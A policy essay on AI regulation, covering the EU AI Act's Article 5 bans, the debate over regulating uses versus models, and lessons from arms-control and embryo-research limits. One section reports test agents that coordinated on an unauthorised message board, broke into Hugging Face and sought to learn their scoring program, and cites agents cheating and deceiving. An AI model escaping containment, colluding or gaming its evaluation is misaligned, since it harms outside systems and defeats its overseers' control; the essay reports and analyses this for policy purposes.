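The closest thing to a real case came from Italy in May 2026. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) reported that the startup Myndoor sold a plug-in for the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams that analysed employees' messages for signs of stress if they chose to switch it on. Their employer could see a weekly report on the whole workforce if at least ten people had used the plug-in. Only one company had ever received a report. Italy's data protection authority found too little evidence that Myndoor had already broken the law, but warned that future reports to employers would probably break it, because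 an employer might work out who was stressed.

The Italian authority cited Article 5's ban on emotion recognition in its warning. But Myndoor analysed only written text, and the Commission's guidelines exclude emotions inferred from text because text is not biometric data. Myndoor would also fall outside the ban under the Danish agency's condition. The Italian authority did not have to decide whether the ban applied, since it based its formal warning on data protection and employment law. Still, two competent regulators could apparently classify the same product differently.

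### Police exceptions for live facial recognition

Live facial recognition is the exception to the usual pattern, because Article 5 bans only its use. A company may still sell the system. Police may identify people in public in real time for these purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
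- to find suspects in crimes that the Act lists, such as murder and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Police may use real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces only if the country has passed a law that allows it. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case they may begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

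Police at a football final could therefore use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child but not for pickpockets. They could still record the crowd and search the footage the next day, because the ban covers only real-time identification. The Act has safeguards for searching recordings, including approval by a judge or another authority, but they are part of the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until December 2027. Until then, any safeguards have to come from data protection law and national law.

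### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. An intelligence service could run live facial recognition without meeting any of the conditions above. If it lent the system to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act would apply.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A company could train a chatbot to manipulate people and study it in a laboratory without breaking Article 5, but it could not try the chatbot on the public, because the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

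Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers under the Act. This matters most for the newest ban: someone who makes a fake nude picture of a neighbour may be committing a crime under national law without breaking Article 5. The exclusion does not cover the company that supplied the tool.

### The ban on AI-made intimate images

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its chatbot, Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. None of the AI Act's eight original bans was written for such images.

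EU lawmakers added one in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it has applied since 2 December. It covers AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, and AI that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

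- It intends the system to produce such material.
- The system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Producing it by accident is not a violation, and a designer may legally use an image generator with weak safeguards for other work.

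| Case | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| An app that undresses people in photographs without checking consent | Yes |
| A general image generator that does the same on a simple request, with no safeguards | Yes |
| A generator with up-to-date safeguards that one user defeats with an unusual trick | Probably not to the provider, if it deals with reported misuse |
| Editing a photograph to show somebody in a bikini | Probably not, if it reveals no intimate parts |
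| Brightening an existing nude photograph | No |
| A cartoonish drawing of a naked body | No |

The EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes would probably not cover fake images of people in bikinis. Such images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, were among the pictures that caused the outrage over Grok, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

People involved in the EU's ban on nudify apps describe it differently. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write it, wanted to ban the technology instead of "reprimanding platforms", according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, said the rules concern purpose and use, not the technology, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

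The wording partly supports both. Lawmakers did not want to stop providers from developing the technical ability to edit images. But for a general-purpose tool, the ban depends on what the system can readily do and how well its provider has safeguarded it, which makes this item the closest in Article 5 to a capability red line. The standard also rises over time, because safeguards are adequate under the law if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. Such safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

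Published models will be the most difficult to judge. If a developer releases an image model with a filter that anyone can delete in a minute, officials will have to decide whether deleting it is a "significant technical modification". If it is, many unprotected copies will fall outside the ban. Otherwise, the developer has to find safeguards that survive publication, which is much harder. The law allows officials to consider open-source release when judging whether a developer's corrective measures are reasonable, but it does not settle whether deleting a filter counts as such a modification.

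### Fines and enforcement so far

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is *lower* (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with an undressing app and a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, and an order to take the app off the market might hurt it more.

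National authorities enforce Article 5 for most systems. The Commission's AI Office enforces it when a provider builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or when a system is part of a very large online platform, as Grok is on X. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Countries may divide their work among several bodies. In Denmark, the digital agency handles five of the original bans and the data protection authority two, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*.

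The bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About six months later, no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026). As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 or used it to order a product off the market. Authorities have instead carried out checks, issued warnings and taken action under other laws.

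| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| January | Commission investigates X over Grok | Digital Services Act |
| May | Italy warns Myndoor | Data protection law, with a reference to Article 5 |
| August | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| September | Denmark completes its first checks on prohibited practices | Article 5 |
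| December | Commission questions Google, Apple and Meta about undressing apps | Digital Services Act |

The August requests concerned safety, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Denmark's checks, announced in Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), included the telemarketing industry, an obvious place to look for manipulation and for software that monitors employees' voices.

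The Commission sent its December requests on the first day of the new ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It asked how app stores and search engines were keeping people away from the banned apps. UA.News, citing Politico, reported that nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet named their regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

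### Testing the list

Most of the bans are easier to define than superintelligence or a dangerous capability, because they name a purpose and often a setting. Before anyone builds software that infers emotions from employees' faces, an official can decide whether it is legal. The bans are less clear where they depend on a matter of degree, such as "significant" harm or "appreciably" impairing a decision. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

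Companies can reasonably complain that they had to comply with vague bans before anyone explained them. The 2025 guidelines were not available in all of the EU's official languages until 29 July 2025, almost six months after the bans took effect. When the intimate-image ban began to apply, the Commission had published only draft guidelines on it, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Commission responds that the guidelines provide examples and legal certainty, though only the Court of Justice can settle disputes, and no Article 5 fine has been imposed that could be challenged there. Lawmakers avoided some of this vagueness in the 2026 ban by setting out separate conditions for providers and deployers.

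Checking compliance is technically simple. Inspectors can look at a product's settings and reports, question the staff who use it, and try it themselves. They seldom need the model's weights or a record of its training. The difficulty is the number of places to check, because any employer, school, shop or police force in the EU could break the rules. Authorities therefore depend on complaints, and individuals can take some cases directly to court, but both require people to know that something has happened. An employee may not know that software is analysing her voice.

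Myndoor shows how a company might evade the bans by relabelling its software's purpose. It described its analysis of employees' messages as "preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance", which sounds like the medical exception. The Italian authority replied that under Italian law this is the job of a company doctor, not the employer. A less scrupulous company could sell the same software as a tool for measuring "energy" or "engagement". Officials can counter this by judging what the software does, not its label, but they have to inspect it first.

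Governments can avoid the bans more simply, by claiming an exception. A minister can describe an operation as a matter of national security, and the people under surveillance will rarely learn enough to challenge the claim. Fines are also less of a threat to the police than to a company, because each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

Digital rights groups campaigned for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places and regard the police exceptions as loopholes. They later objected to the 2026 amendments, which EDRi, a network of such groups, calls "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply" in *The AI Omnibus* (2026). The criticism is persuasive for practices that narrowly escape an Article 5 ban, because many of them are high-risk uses, such as searching recorded footage for faces or analysing customers' emotions. The high-risk rules are postponed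 until December 2027, so until then these uses will be almost unregulated while similar practices are banned. The EU says that it postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that the changes do not reduce the level of protection.

Critics of the intimate-image ban worry more about the burden on victims. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects to the requirement that a victim be identifiable, because it makes protection harder to get. The researcher Silvia Semenzin thinks whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent. The law goes some way towards this by requiring tools made for intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. An inspector could upload a colleague's photograph to check whether a tool asks for the person's consent, without having to find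 a victim.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that the tools should be banned because removing images after the harm is done is not enough. The Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* (2026) also quotes her promise to hold providers to account if they do too little. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Entrevue that the ban should at least make large companies think harder about safeguards. Fines are less of a threat to anonymous websites hosted outside the EU. For those, the campaign group Witness wants authorities to act against the app stores, platforms and payment services that the sites depend on. The Commission's questions to Google, Apple and Meta are a step in that direction, but do not cover payments.

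## Restricting uses instead of models: the argument and the 2026 evidence

The EU bans some uses of AI and also puts duties on the developers of the most capable models. Some technologists and investors think governments should regulate only uses. They would leave developers free to train and publish models, and punish people who do harm with them.

### The case for regulating only uses

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and Coursera, argued for regulating uses instead of models in a 2024 Time essay against SB 1047, the California bill on large models. An electric motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, he wrote, and it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology like the motor, so he thinks its safety depends much more on the application than on the model. He argues that neither a motor manufacturer nor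 an AI developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse its product, and that it is wrong to make either of them liable.

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) adds a legal argument. If someone injures a person with a hammer, he argues, the law punishes the attacker and has no separate regime for making hammers. Laws against fraud and discrimination contain no exception for AI. He thinks prosecutors may need money and technical training to enforce them, but rules about how engineers build a model do not help a fraud victim.

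Both men also object to the cost of compliance, since large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to it and start-ups can't. Ng expects the burden to discourage developers from publishing models, which academics need in order to study advanced systems and find their faults. He suspects that some large companies want this result. In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that they hype fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest too, since it invests in the start-ups that would bear the costs.

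The argument also depends on AI rarely doing serious harm unless somebody misuses it. Ng openly accepts this. He told the same forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century, and in September 2026 he called such warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

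Neither Ng nor Andreessen Horowitz now insists on regulating uses alone. The firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* starts with punishing harmful uses, but it also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including evading human control. In a mid-2026 letter in his newsletter, The Batch, Ng acknowledged a "legitimate risk" from Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws. He accepted an executive order under which companies voluntarily share frontier models with the government. He still fears overreaction, which he compares to some American states requiring hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money.

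### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of large models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security".
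- The bill ignored whether a system was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. It applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system.

Only the second reason supports regulating uses. The first is that the bill covered too little, which would more naturally be fixed with a better test of which models are dangerous. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, complained in a statement from his office that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, a gap that SB 53 later partly filled.

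### The case for limits on models as well

Supporters of limits on models doubt that AI is much like a motor, because a motor does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine, whereas an AI agent can plan and carry out a long series of steps that nobody specified. Yoshua Bengio says that tests have shown for months that agents will cheat and deceive to reach unintended goals. He wants governments to prevent such behaviour instead of dealing with the consequences afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*.

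They also point out that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. Punishment may deter a user who fears the police, but it will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service or a criminal in a country that does not extradite.

Even when a company keeps its model on its own servers, it may not know who the users are. The Batch summarises a report by the think tank ChinaTalk on resellers of American models in mainland China, where the developers do not officially sell them. Some reportedly sell access to Claude at a tenth of the usual price, and some use stolen credit cards or fake identities. The report relies largely on interviews, and nobody has independently verified all of it. Anthropic separately said it had detected 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. A prosecutor without the company's logs would have even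 more trouble finding those users.

The Batch draws a different lesson, that restrictions can fail to stop determined people while harming honest ones. That is true of restrictions on who may buy access, but less true of a limit on training or releasing a model, because only a few companies would have to obey it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills and, for the test, had made them less likely to refuse, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had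 detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to METR's figures, reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Early accounts said the agents wanted to steal the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

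Other companies have had similar trouble. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models hacked outside systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. The article also mentions Google when describing the growing number of reports of rogue agents.

These cases contradict the claim that harm depends on how customers use a product. No customer or criminal was involved in July, and OpenAI wanted to measure the models, not attack anyone. A defender of use rules could answer that testing is a use and OpenAI was the user. I think this is a fair reply, but it gives up much of the original position, because the law would then govern what a developer does in its own laboratory before it has a product to sell. Perault wants to leave development alone.

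### Which rule would have applied in time?

| Rule | Would it have applied before the attack? |
|---|---|
| Ban on listed uses | No. OpenAI was not pursuing a listed purpose |
| Law against hacking | It already applied, but mainly as a threat of punishment afterwards |
| Capability line | Yes, if its safeguards covered internal tests |
| Compute threshold | Probably, but most current duties do not say how to run a test |
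| Rule on testing conditions | Yes, from the start of the test |

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the legal system already handles cyberattacks well. In Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026), he calls for governments to enforce existing law and adapt it to AI. His view matters because his company was the victim, although the company also depends on people being free to publish models. One difficulty is that hacking offences usually require intent, and according to the newsletter Live in the Future (2026), no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system acts. Delangue also wants companies to be required to report attacks by agents publicly, as The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports. He stopped short of backing a bill that would let the Department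 of Homeland Security throttle or shut down a model during a loss of control.

In July, Sol had already reached a capability line, OpenAI's High level for hacking, and the agents still got out. Companies run hacking tests to learn whether a model has crossed such a line, so a rule that applies only after the result cannot make the test itself safe. A regulator could avoid this problem by presuming that an untested model is at least as dangerous as its predecessor.

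A compute threshold would have identified OpenAI as a company to watch, but by itself it would not have changed the test environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that even the scope of the EU's duty to report serious incidents is uncertain. OpenAI did not report another incident, which involved RubyGems.

A rule on testing conditions comes closest to addressing the problem. It could require a test network with no route to the internet, live monitoring, and someone with the authority to stop the test. Some evidence suggests it would have helped. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees said the executives replied that testing had to go as fast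 as possible to keep releases on time, and added no security. A legal duty to monitor tests would have made it much riskier for the executives to give that reply.

Liability could support such a rule. Gabriel Weil argues, in an article Hashim mentions in *The AI slowdown is coming*, that AI companies need rules like those for keepers of wild animals, who generally have to pay for the harm their animals do even if they were careful. Ng objects to liability because a developer can't control strangers, but that objection doesn't apply to agents the developer runs itself.

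### A failure of containment?

A common reply is that the incidents show only that companies contained their tests badly. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, thinks it is a mistake to blame the agent instead of the organisation that designed and "insufficiently contained" it. She would require testing before deployment, incident reports, liability for foreseeable harm, and enforceable conditions for releasing autonomous abilities. Gary Marcus makes a related point in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have prevented the attack, so the attack shows roughly the worst the models could do, not how the product behaves in ordinary use.

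I agree that a better test environment is the first remedy, and the incident does not by itself justify banning models above a certain size or ability. But whether an environment is secure depends on the model being tested, and a weaker model would probably have stayed inside this one. Marcus expects more such incidents, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent them as agents improve. If they are right, a testing rule has to require stronger containment for more capable models, so it needs a capability line to determine how much containment a model requires.

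Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, accepts a drastic version of this. He opposes a general slowdown and says governments should apply the laws they have. But if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, he says, "we have to shut the labs down". Shutting them down would restrict models more severely than Amodei's speed limit. Huang and the supporters of limits on models therefore disagree mainly about whether companies can contain their experiments.

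The July incident also partly supports Ng's defence of open models. According to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, so the company used GLM 5.2, a model with published weights. A ban on publishing strong models could have deprived it of that help. Marcus notes that attackers could also use open models and strip out their safeguards, and finds the net effect hard to assess.

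### What use rules do better

Many harms don't require a powerful model. Suppose a welfare office scores a million people using 100 facts about each, and cuts the benefits of those with low scores. A simple statistical program could learn the scoring formula in 100 passes through the data. At about four operations per fact in each pass, that takes 4 × 10^10 operations, while the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 is roughly 250 trillion times higher. The program also has none of the abilities that capability red lines would cover. A compute or capability limit low enough to cover this program would also cover nearly all software.

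A use rule can deal with the program because it applies to what the office does with the scores. Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings is most persuasive here. Use rules can also deal with manipulative sales systems and apps that make fake nude pictures, both of which can work with modest models. Ng's examples of good AI law include federal guidance on fake product reviews and the Defiance Act, a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography that the US Senate passed unanimously in 2024.

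Rules on use can also distinguish between good and bad uses of the same ability, which a limit on the model cannot do. A regulator can allow face-matching software to unlock its owner's phone but forbid using it to pick a protester out of a crowd. Better algorithms don't make such rules obsolete, because making a fake nude picture of a colleague without her consent does the same harm whether the model took 10^20 operations to train or 10^27.

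## What limits on other technologies show about where to draw the line

Long before AI, governments had to choose whether to restrict uses or things. Five earlier restraints each drew the line differently, based on a purpose, a measured quantity, a date, a number of days or an expected property.

### A purpose with a list beside it: chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest of the five to the use rules that Ng and Perault favour. The definition published by its inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the type and quantity fit those purposes.

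The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose because ordinary industry needs many poisonous chemicals. Chlorine, which killed soldiers in the First World War, also disinfects drinking water. The treaty therefore allows countries to make chlorine but not to fill bombs with it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the permitted purposes for toxic chemicals, such as industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement, and forbids their use for anything else. Article 5 of the EU AI Act instead lists forbidden practices and does not prohibit others. The Convention's approach leaves fewer gaps, but it works because "other peaceful purposes" describes the harmless uses of chemicals well enough. It would not work for AI, because a manipulative sales system is peaceful but still harmful.

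Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the Convention adds three lists of named chemicals, called Schedules. Factories that make listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare their production and accept inspections. A chemical can go on Schedule 1, the strictest, if somebody has developed it as a weapon (OPCW, 2019) or if it is risky for other reasons, such as having a structure close to that of a listed poison. The lists are only a guide for inspections, and an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*

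In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The attack was still illegal because the treaty's purpose rule bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Member states added Novichok agents to the treaty's Schedule 1 list in 2019, more than a year after the attack.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mixed record. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Countries were supposed to destroy their stockpiles within ten years, with one possible extension to 2012, according to *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). The United States did not finish until 2023. Still, inspectors watched countries destroy their declared stockpiles, which would not have been possible under a rule about intentions alone.

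Article 5 has the purpose rule but not the list. Regulators could add a list by requiring companies to register any product that can read emotions or match faces, whatever they say it is for. Inspectors could then use the register to decide which employers to visit, and would depend less on complaints. Registration would not make a product illegal.

### A number that nobody could measure exactly: nuclear tests

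In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The number had little to do with danger. In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine report that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. They think 150 was chosen mostly because it hardly affected the American weapons programme.

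The limit took effect in 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the threshold. A companion treaty applied the limit to explosions for purposes such as excavation, so that neither country could pass off a weapon test as engineering. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the treaties also allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

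Each country estimated the other's yields from the seismic waves that the explosions sent through the Earth. Analysts measured a magnitude, m, and converted it into a yield, q, with the formula

m = A + B log q + bias correction.

They took A and B from past explosions of known yield, which for the Americans were mainly tests in Nevada. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the cold rock under the main Soviet test site transmits it well, so the same bomb looks bigger at the Soviet site. In 1965, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

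Random error remained even with the right correction. Officials said the method was accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The chances below are based on that accuracy and assume that the errors follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale.

| True yield | Chance that it reads above 150 kt | Chance that it reads above 300 kt |
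|---|---|---|
| 150 kt (legal) | 50% | 2.5% |
| 200 kt (illegal) | 79% | 13% |
| 300 kt (illegal) | 97.5% | 50% |

If analysts call every reading above 150 kilotons a violation, they will wrongly accuse a country half the time when it tests right at the limit. If they wait for a reading of 300, they will miss a 200-kiloton test seven times out of eight. Repeated violations are easier to detect, because a country that tests three times at 200 kilotons has less than a 1% chance that all three readings fall at or below 150. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, therefore argued that a country could not rely on measurement error to hide cheating.

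The American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s. Its analysts had adopted only about half the bias correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, as did about the same number of American tests when analysts used the same methods. All these estimates were within the expected scatter. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the false accusations on a failure to allow for geology.

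Sceptics, including the Heritage Foundation in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, argued that the treaty could not be verified at all. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, agreed that distant seismic stations were not accurate enough. The sceptics' critics were not neutral either. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted further limits on testing.

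The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. At a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The two countries ratified the treaty in December 1990 with a protocol that, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, included seismic monitoring of tests above 50 kilotons, measurements at the site and data exchanges.

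A numerical limit on AI would cause the same trouble if the measurement were poor. Training compute would work fairly well, since the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Capability scores would work much worse. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 5 to 40 hours, a factor of eight, while the range that led to a decade of accusations spanned a factor of four.

Legislators could reduce this problem by stating in the rule how large the measurement error is, how many tests to run, and what result justifies an inspection rather than a penalty. To reveal bias, they would also need a case with a known answer, like the Alaskan test. For AI, this could be a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a dangerous ability and hide it.

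Better measurement alone would not have ended the nuclear dispute, though. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle was that several American administrations did not want further limits on testing. Uncertainty gave them a respectable reason to delay. AI companies and governments that dislike a limit will be able to give the same reason.

### A date: the nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Other countries that join promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tracks their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology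 and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament.

The negotiators wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers at five, and a date in the past gave no country a reason to hurry, unlike the future date in the threshold treaty. The line is also easy to apply because it depends on a few well-known explosions.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognizes only five nuclear powers, those that tested a device before 1967, but other countries now have nuclear weapons. India tested a device in 1974 and could join only by giving up its weapons, so it stayed out. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested three years later. Amending the treaty requires the agreement of all five recognized powers, so the cutoff date is practically impossible to move. Yet nearly every other country has joined, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before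 doing so.

Several AI proposals set a cutoff date. Sanders' data-centre bill would freeze capacity on the day it became law, and the Sanders-Casar pause would apparently leave models already on sale alone. Officials would rarely argue about whether a model came out before a given day. But a cutoff date doesn't measure danger, and India's nuclear weapons are no safer because it developed them late. A company could keep selling an unsafe model already on the market, while a competitor with a safer one might have to wait.

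A long debate before such a law passed would also encourage companies to release models early, unless legislators set a cutoff date in the past. A treaty that froze an American or Chinese lead would have to offer other countries something in return, such as the advanced chips in Belfield's plan. He warns that the international system for nuclear energy took decades to build.

### Fourteen days: embryo research

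In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and governments had to decide how long scientists could grow embryos in a dish. A US government board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979. Britain's Warnock Committee recommended in 1984 that no embryo outside the body should live "beyond fourteen days after fertilization", as quoted in *The beginning of becoming a human*.

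British law limits embryo research to 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The reason for the limit was biological. The streak is a line of cells that appears around day 15, from which the body begins to take shape. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that by then the embryo can no longer split into twins, so it is arguably a single individual.

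Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the committee that proposed the 14-day limit on human embryo research, favoured a fixed number of days because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). *The 14-day rule* (Lovell-Badge, 2022) reports that 12 of 22 leading research countries have adopted the limit.

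Some people thought any research on human embryos was immoral, but embryologists had little reason to object to the 14-day limit, because their embryos died after about a week. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* describes how two teams, one American and one British, kept embryos alive almost to the limit in 2016 and then stopped. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited activities.

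The society's working group explains its reasoning in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021). Most members wanted to extend the limit, because a blanket ban could block research into early pregnancy loss and other problems. They set no new number of days, but special committees could review proposals to go past 14 days where national law and public opinion allowed it. Kathy Niakan, a member of the group, told reporters that this was "not a green light" (Live Science, *Influential panel recommends removing '14-day rule' on lab-grown embryos*). Critics published by the Royal Society of Canada replied that the stem cell society had no good reason to drop the limit before the public had debated it, and that countries without laws on embryo research could become havens for it.

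National laws have been slower to change. The British regulator, the HFEA, has recommended a limit of up to 28 days, with approval for each project, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The government said in July 2025 that it had no plans to change the law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research but kept the 14-day maximum, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

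The voluntary limit lasted no more than five years after it became a real obstacle, while the legal ones have held so far. AI companies' own thresholds have also failed to hold once they became obstacles. Support for a distant limit, such as a ban on superintelligence or Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations, is therefore weak evidence that people will accept it once it gets in their way. But that support is a good reason to pass a law early, before anyone has to give anything up to comply.

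The 14-day limit also doesn't work for the embryo-like structures that scientists can now make from stem cells. Nobody fertilised them, so there is no day from which to count, and Clark and colleagues decided that the rule should not apply. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, wants separate rules for them, including a ban on implanting one in a person or animal. Distillation causes a similar problem for compute thresholds. One partial solution, based on the British law's "whichever comes first", is to pair a compute threshold with the event it stands for, such as a model acquiring a particular dangerous skill.

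### Names or properties: dangerous viruses

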